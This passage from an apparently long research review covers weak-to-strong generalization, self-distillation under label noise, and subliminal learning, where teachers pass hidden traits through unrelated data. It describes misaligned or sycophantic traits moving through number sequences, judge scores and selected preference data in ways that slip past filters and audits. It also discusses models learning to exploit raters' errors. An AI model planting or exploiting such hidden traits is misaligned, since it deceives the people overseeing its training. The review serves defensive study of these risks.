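*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in a regression setting, a student trained on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the truth as the number of labels grows. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, a student can filter out much of a teacher's random variation, but the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can do. To match a teacher with blind spots, the student discards information that it could have learned.

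*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that rely on misleading cues. For example, photographs of cows usually show pasture and those of camels desert, so a model that has seen few exceptions may judge the animal by the background. If exceptions are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels, a student with enough labels always does better than its supervisor. If their frequency differs, the student can fail to outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

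Results improved across ten pairs of models when the student was retrained on the examples it was most confident about. But the supervisors in this theory learned from labels that were right on average, and their bias came from seeing too few exceptions. Raters who believe something false are a harder case, because their labels on the exceptions are wrong too.

A change in the data can also make the student perform worse than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that this happened often with ordinary training. Their method trains the student on a weighted combination of several supervisors' labels and learns the weights during training. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and beat other methods by over 30% on unfamiliar data.

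### Whether stronger reward models correct weaker ones

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the experiment with public preference data. They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset, had it relabel the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. The table shows how many points more accurate the student was than its supervisor on new pairs from the same dataset.

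| Dataset | Llama, 1 billion to 8 billion | Qwen, 1.7 billion to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | +1.71 | −3.06 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | +3.13 | +0.45 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.74 | −0.41 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | +3.09 | +1.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.91 | +0.82 |
| RAIL | +1.03 | −0.51 |

The students gained 1.2 points on average, but three of the twelve did worse than their supervisors. The Llama students recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap, far more than the 10% that Burns and colleagues reported, but the gaps were only about 2 to 5 points. Some of the Qwen gaps were too narrow for the percentage to be useful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a gain of 0.82 points counts as recovering about 1,000% of the gap.

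When Le and colleagues tested the ordinary students on datasets they had not trained on, the students beat their supervisors in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 2.4 points on average. These results are more encouraging than the paper's warning that success on one dataset may not carry over to others. The students scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on original labels from the test dataset, but only about 1.2 points of that gap came from the weak labels. The rest remained when the strong model trained on original labels from the same dataset as the students.

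The ANCHOR method penalizes the student for moving its internal representations away from those of the pretrained model. With Llama on HelpSteer3, it raised the student's gain over its supervisor from 1.71 to 3.57 points. On average, students trained with ANCHOR scored about as well on familiar data as models trained on the original labels. This suggests that ordinary training on weak labels overwrites something useful the pretrained model had learned.

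As with the ChatGPT data, the reference labels came from the datasets, so these experiments can't show whether a strong reward model corrects a bias in those labels. Testing that would require comparing the model's judgments with those of people who know more than the raters. Burns and colleagues suggest a version of this test in which third graders supervise a strong model.

### The intended concept or the raters' errors

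Researchers disagree about whether a much more capable model would learn the errors in human labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that it would, and that a better learner makes the problem worse. He describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so in his view the best explanation of their ratings also predicts their errors. A system that learned this explanation perfectly would give high scores to answers that exploit those errors.

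Paul Christiano and colleagues stated a related worry more precisely as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose people train a model to answer questions, and the model has information that they lack. It could learn to report its own best estimate, or to predict what a human would believe and report that. Both rules give the same answers where people are right, but the second fits the labels better where people are wrong. Burns and colleagues call a model that learned the second rule a "human simulator".

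A rough calculation shows how quickly labels can favor the human simulator. Suppose a truth-based rule gives every label a 10% chance of being wrong, and a rater-based rule does the same except on leftover rice, where the chance is 60%. If 60% of the labels on leftover rice really are wrong, each label on leftover rice multiplies the odds in favor of the rater-based rule by about 2.1 on average. A learner that initially favored the truth-based rule by a million to one would switch after about 18 of these labels. Neural networks don't weigh rules this explicitly, but a preference for the truth may similarly not survive much data.

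*Alignment By Default* (John Wentworth, 2020) makes a case for optimism. A model trained to predict a great deal of text may already have a simple internal representation of what people value, as image models have one for trees. Labels would then only have to point to that concept, rather than teach it. If the labels are noisy enough, using the existing concept may score best among the strategies that training finds, even though modeling the raters would score higher.

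This requires labels good enough to identify the right concept but too poor to reveal how the raters go wrong, and Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. He gives a 70% chance that predictive training produces a simple representation of human values, and then a 10% to 20% chance that this path leads to an aligned system. He expects it to fail mainly because developers would keep the systems that look right to them, so their errors of judgment would affect which systems are kept, just as the raters' errors affect the labels.

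The experiments by Burns and colleagues contain evidence for both sides. Their largest students copied the fewest mistakes, which fits Wentworth's account. A test of what students had learned internally also fits it. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's representations was right 72% of the time. After the model had trained on weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Training on faulty labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the model's representations, and the classifier was noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

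But accuracy would rise and then fall like this if a student learned the intended concept first and its supervisor's errors later. The test with the supervisor's opinion in the prompt also supports this explanation, since the students did no better than their supervisors once imitation became easy.

The language tasks may also make Wentworth's account look stronger than it is, because GPT-4's pretraining text probably contained people's answers to similar questions. As a check, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a vision model pretrained without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images, the student on 64.2% and the ceiling model on 74.9%, so the student recovered 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling model. The intended concept can therefore be available to a student that has never seen anyone apply it, at least for recognizing objects.

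Imitation of the supervisor's mistakes is harder to rule out. The students' pretraining consisted largely of predicting what people write, and gave them little practice at predicting small language models. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, so a model trained on human labels may copy its supervisors' mistakes much more easily than these students did.

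## What passes from teacher to student in distillation

Developers usually distill from a teacher that is at least as capable as the student, either to get a cheaper model or to produce training data in bulk. The teacher's outputs may be probabilities, such as "70% A, 30% B", or only text.

### How graded predictions average out mistakes

In self-distillation, the student has the same design as the teacher, and the teacher's graded predictions can still correct random label errors. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) shows that self-distillation works much like averaging the labels of similar examples.

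Suppose a teacher and its student each make predictions halfway between a training example's own label and the average label of similar examples. The right answer is A for all of the examples, but 30% are labeled B. For a correctly labeled example, the teacher gives A a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 85%. For a mislabeled one, it gives A 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, so it repeats the mistake. The student trains on these probabilities, which still average 70%, and gives A 77.5% for the correctly labeled examples and 52.5% for the mislabeled ones. It gets every example right, though it is less confident than the teacher on the correctly labeled ones.

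The repair works only if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If the developer rounded them to a plain A or B, the student would receive the original labels, mistakes included. Most of the labels must also be right. On the question about leftover rice, 60% are wrong, so the average probability of the right answer is 40%. For a correctly labeled example, that probability then falls from 70% in the teacher to 55% in the student and 47.5% in the student's own student, which gets the example wrong.

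### When self-distillation helps

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, study a student that minimizes

ξ × (loss against the teacher's predictions) + (1 − ξ) × (loss against the original labels).

In linear regression with independent label noise that averages zero, raising ξ, the weight on the teacher's predictions, from 0 to 1 makes the student less sensitive to the noise. It also adds bias, because the student reproduces the shrinkage from the teacher's regularization. The best ξ rises with the amount of noise and can exceed 1. At ξ = 1.5, for example, the original labels have a weight of −0.5, so training pushes the student's predictions away from them.

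When labels in a two-class problem are randomly flipped, the flip rate affects whether the student corrects the teacher's errors. At low rates, the teacher predicts the correct labels despite the flips, so the student has no errors to correct. At intermediate rates, the teacher repeats the wrong labels and the student corrects them all. Close to 50%, neither model corrects them all. For one regularization setting, Das and Sanghavi prove that the student corrects all of the teacher's errors at flip rates between 37.5% and 46.1%, and their calculations show that the true range is wider. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all examples in a class are equally similar, and that examples from different classes have no similarity.

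They also trained the last layer of an image classifier, the teacher, on corrupted labels, then trained a student only on the teacher's predictions (ξ = 1). The table shows how many points more accurate the student was than its teacher.

| Labels corrupted | Caltech-256, random errors | CIFAR-100, random errors | CIFAR-100, confusion between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
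| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +1.19 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +2.80 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +4.19 |

The gains at 50% corruption would not carry over to preference comparisons. In these datasets the wrong labels are spread over at least four other classes, so the correct class is still the most common label. A comparison has only two possible labels, so flipping half of the labels in a dataset leaves no signal.

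A student may also beat its teacher only because the teacher was poorly regularized. Das and Sanghavi prove that in some cases a teacher with well-chosen regularization does as well as the best self-distilled student. Jeong and Chung find that more rounds of distillation can hurt, because the averaging at first pools examples of the same class but eventually blends the classes together. Soft predictions are not always the best targets either. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025), which analyzes linear models, the most useful teacher gave more extreme probabilities than the model would have given by itself.

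Often the teacher's original labels are no longer available, and the student trains on the teacher's predictions for new inputs. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) shows that such a student can be much worse than its teacher. In ridge regression, a weighted combination of the two models' predictions almost always beats the teacher if the weight is right. The right weight may be negative, and estimating it requires a small set of correctly labeled examples, because unlabeled data alone isn't enough.

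### Traits in data that never mentions them

If a teacher recommends reheating the rice, a student that imitates its answers will learn to do the same, and a developer could try to filter those answers out. Filtering may not be enough. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Their main experiment had five steps:

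1. Give a teacher model a trait, for example with standing instructions that it loves owls.
2. Have it do an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of numbers.
3. Filter out every output that breaks the required format or refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
5. Ask this student about its favorite animal.

The student tended to share the teacher's preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behavior through worked solutions to math problems.

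The amount of transfer varies widely. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls and trained students on its number sequences. The students mentioned owls in 55.6% of their answers to questions about animals, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tried nine animals and ten tasks, and found that news summaries almost always passed on a love of whales but never a love of giraffes.

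Some of this transfer may come from references that a crude filter misses. When Egan and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for lions extend lists of human names, "Lionel" and "Leo" were common in the lists that passed a format and vocabulary check. A second filter, using GPT-4.1, removed those names and kept only 5,590 of 24,857 lists. Vo and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only digits, spaces and punctuation.

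Students don't always acquire exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colors and found strong transfer between similar colors. Testing a student only for the trait its teacher is known to have could therefore miss a closely related trait that it acquired.

If faulty labels make a teacher sycophantic or malicious, it might pass on those habits through correct answers about unrelated topics. This is an extrapolation so far, because these experiments gave the teacher its trait through instructions or dedicated fine-tuning, not through errors in human labels.

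### Why a shared starting model matters

Subliminal learning through number sequences works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and with a squared-error loss the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent toward the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size, and

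(student's step) · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore can't point away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from a different model, JΔ doesn't describe the difference in outputs, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even when both start from the same model, the guarantee covers only one small step and gives no estimate of how much of the trait will transfer.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the alignment lasts over many training steps. The teacher was a small network with ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to match the extra outputs on images of pure noise, yet it correctly identified 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

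The update that matched the extra outputs also pointed toward better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. A milder remedy, penalizing early movement away from the starting model, left accuracy at 49%.

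In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues trace the effect in language models to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activity. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like adding such a vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's number sequences gave the student a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced much of the preference, and reversing the student's change along that vector removed over half of the effect. When they removed the vector from the teacher while the teacher wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred.

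This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired the preferences that a steering vector could induce in the original model. The vector had no effect for four animals, and none of those preferences transferred. The same vector affects both a model's answers about animals and the numbers it generates, but the link between the two is specific to the model. Vectors from a Qwen model made that model's number sequences easier to predict, but vectors from OLMo, a different model, made them harder to predict.

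Subliminal learning may depend on how developers fine-tune. Blank and colleagues found it in language models only with low-rank training, which restricts the update to a small set of added parameters. Nief and colleagues, whose work Vo and colleagues discuss, also found that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters and call it an artifact of the low-rank method. Kitkana and Arora's digit network shows that low-rank training isn't necessary in general, but that network is very different from a language model.

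### Hidden traits in scores and selected comparisons

An AI judge can pass on a hidden preference to a student model through its scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi had small Llama and Qwen students write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge, a copy of the same model with a favorite animal, scored the lists, and the student trained on those scores with GRPO. For each run, they trained a matching student under a judge that preferred a different animal.

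In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference measurably shifted toward its judge's favorite. The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on the paper's scale means the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the students. In several settings, the animals the students named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in another model family. But when they used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those traits appeared in the students' answers.

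Choosing which human comparisons to keep can have a similar effect without anyone changing a label. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe and use logit-linear selection, a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) devised. It prompts a model with a description of a trait, scores existing comparisons by how well they agree with the prompted model, and keeps those that agree most. Hu and colleagues used it to select parts of a public preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, that made models sycophantic or misaligned. Unlike traits carried by number sequences, these traits also transferred to different student models.

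Selecting which comparisons to keep can create a bias even when every label is a rater's genuine choice. Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good, and raters choose the warmer one half the time. If the selection keeps 80% of the pairs in which the warmer answer won and 20% of the others, the warmer answer wins 80% of the remaining comparisons. A reward model trained on them would then score warmer answers 1.39 higher. Checking labels one at a time would not reveal the bias, because it comes from which pairs are missing.

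### Looking for an unknown trait

Most defenses against subliminal learning require the developer to know what trait to look for. Egan and colleagues proposed a method in October 2026 that doesn't:

1. Have the suspect teacher produce datasets for several different tasks.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the starting model on each dataset and record how its parameters change.
3. Find the direction of change that is most consistent across tasks, by weighing the average change in each direction against its variance.
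4. Exaggerate that direction in a model to see what it does, or remove it.

The method relies on a trait affecting every task about equally, while the effects of useful skills vary from task to task. Suppose that, across tasks, the change along the trait direction averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the change along a skill direction averages 10 with a variance of 25. The ratios of average to variance are 100 and 0.4, so the trait stands out even though its average change is a tenth as large.

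Egan and colleagues report that removing the direction suppressed the animal preference in every task without harming performance, though they did not measure performance on coding. When they amplified the direction, the model began to name the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an investigator could recognize the trait without knowing it in advance. They give no overall success rate for this. The method also returns a direction when there is no trait to find. They tested it on one 7-billion-parameter model and only on animal preferences, and they gave the teacher the same instruction in every task. The assumption of consistency could fail for a backdoor that appears only after a trigger, or for a habit of agreeing with users, which matters more in conversation than in arithmetic.

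Hu and colleagues examine the dataset by searching for the instruction that would make the starting model most likely to produce it. They optimize a prompt made of numbers instead of words, then ask the model to put it into words. In tests with four animals, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal, while seven methods without this second step never did. The data came from a teacher given a short written instruction, which suits a method that searches for one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies traits from the change in the student's parameters, without access to the training data.

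False alarms are a serious problem when an investigator doesn't know whether there is anything to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on transcripts from models with planted quirks. The auditor identified the quirks more often in distilled students than in their teachers. But when an ordinary Llama model was instructed not to deny having goals, the auditor correctly found no hidden quirk in only 8% of trials. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time.

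### Errors along a chain of models

Many models now learn from the outputs of earlier models, so errors can pass through several rounds of distillation. In an illustration with invented numbers, human labels start with 20% random errors and 5% systematic ones, and each round halves the random errors and copies the systematic ones exactly.

| Stage | Random errors | Systematic errors | Total | Systematic share of errors |
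|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 20% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| After one stage | 10% | 5% | 15% | 33% |
| After two stages | 5% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| After three stages | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 67% |

The final model makes fewer than a third as many errors as the labels, but two thirds of its errors follow a pattern. These errors are also harder to notice, because models from the same chain would agree on them.

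The experiments support this illustration's general direction more than its numbers. Burns and colleagues found that students learned their supervisor's patterned errors but not randomly flipped labels, and Das and Sanghavi's students outperformed their teachers by more when more labels were wrong. But random errors probably don't halve at every stage, because the benefit of repeated self-distillation fades and then reverses, as Jeong and Chung show.

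The systematic part may not stay at 5% either. In the film-review experiment by Lang and colleagues, the student corrected most of a crude rule's mistakes on negative reviews. If each stage removed a fifth of the systematic errors, 2.6% would remain after three stages, still about half of the total. A stage of reinforcement learning could instead increase them, since strong optimization can turn a 55–45 split among raters into a much more lopsided split in the model's outputs.

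Vo and colleagues measured how a hidden trait changed over ten generations of students. Each student wrote the number sequences that trained the next, and each new student started from a fresh copy of the same Qwen model. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the original teachers to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. This contradicts the assumption that a systematic trait passes from teacher to student unchanged, at least when the data contains no visible example of it.

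The owl preference faded more slowly inside the models than in their answers. In the tenth generation, the internal shift associated with it was still 57.5% as large as in the teachers. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt that the students had trained with, the students stopped mentioning owls, but the internal shift remained. A developer who tested them only without the prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone.

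These figures come from three chains, and the researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their outputs passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of outputs that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, and a chain whose teacher wrote mostly text instead of numbers died out. Ten generations are also too few to tell whether the preference disappears or levels off. Vo and colleagues describe a related study by Roe and colleagues, in which the training text openly showed the trait. In that study, the seven traits tested usually weakened or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the quality of the writing fell.

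None of these experiments follows an error in human labels through a reward model, a policy and several generations of students. Vo and colleagues also leave open what happens to a harmful trait, to chains that continue training the same model instead of restarting, and to students that learn from several teachers at once.

### How model collapse differs

Training on earlier models' outputs can also cause model collapse, in which each generation produces a narrower range of outputs and performs worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) traces this to errors that build up as each model learns from a limited sample of an imperfect predecessor's output. As these errors build up, rare patterns disappear and common ones make up more of the output.

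Collapse can happen even when every label is correct. Suppose one answer in 100 about leftover rice mentions the toxin, and the next model learns about rice only from 100 of these answers. The chance that none of them mentions the toxin is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Then later models in the chain can't recover the fact from their predecessors' answers. A rare mistake could vanish in the same way, but a common one would tend to survive. Subliminal learning, by contrast, can pass on a trait without making the student any less capable.

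The remedies differ as well. Xie and Hu cite several studies in which keeping enough real data in each generation's training set limited collapse. Keeping real data would preserve rare facts, but if the human data includes advice to reheat the rice, each new generation would also learn that mistake.
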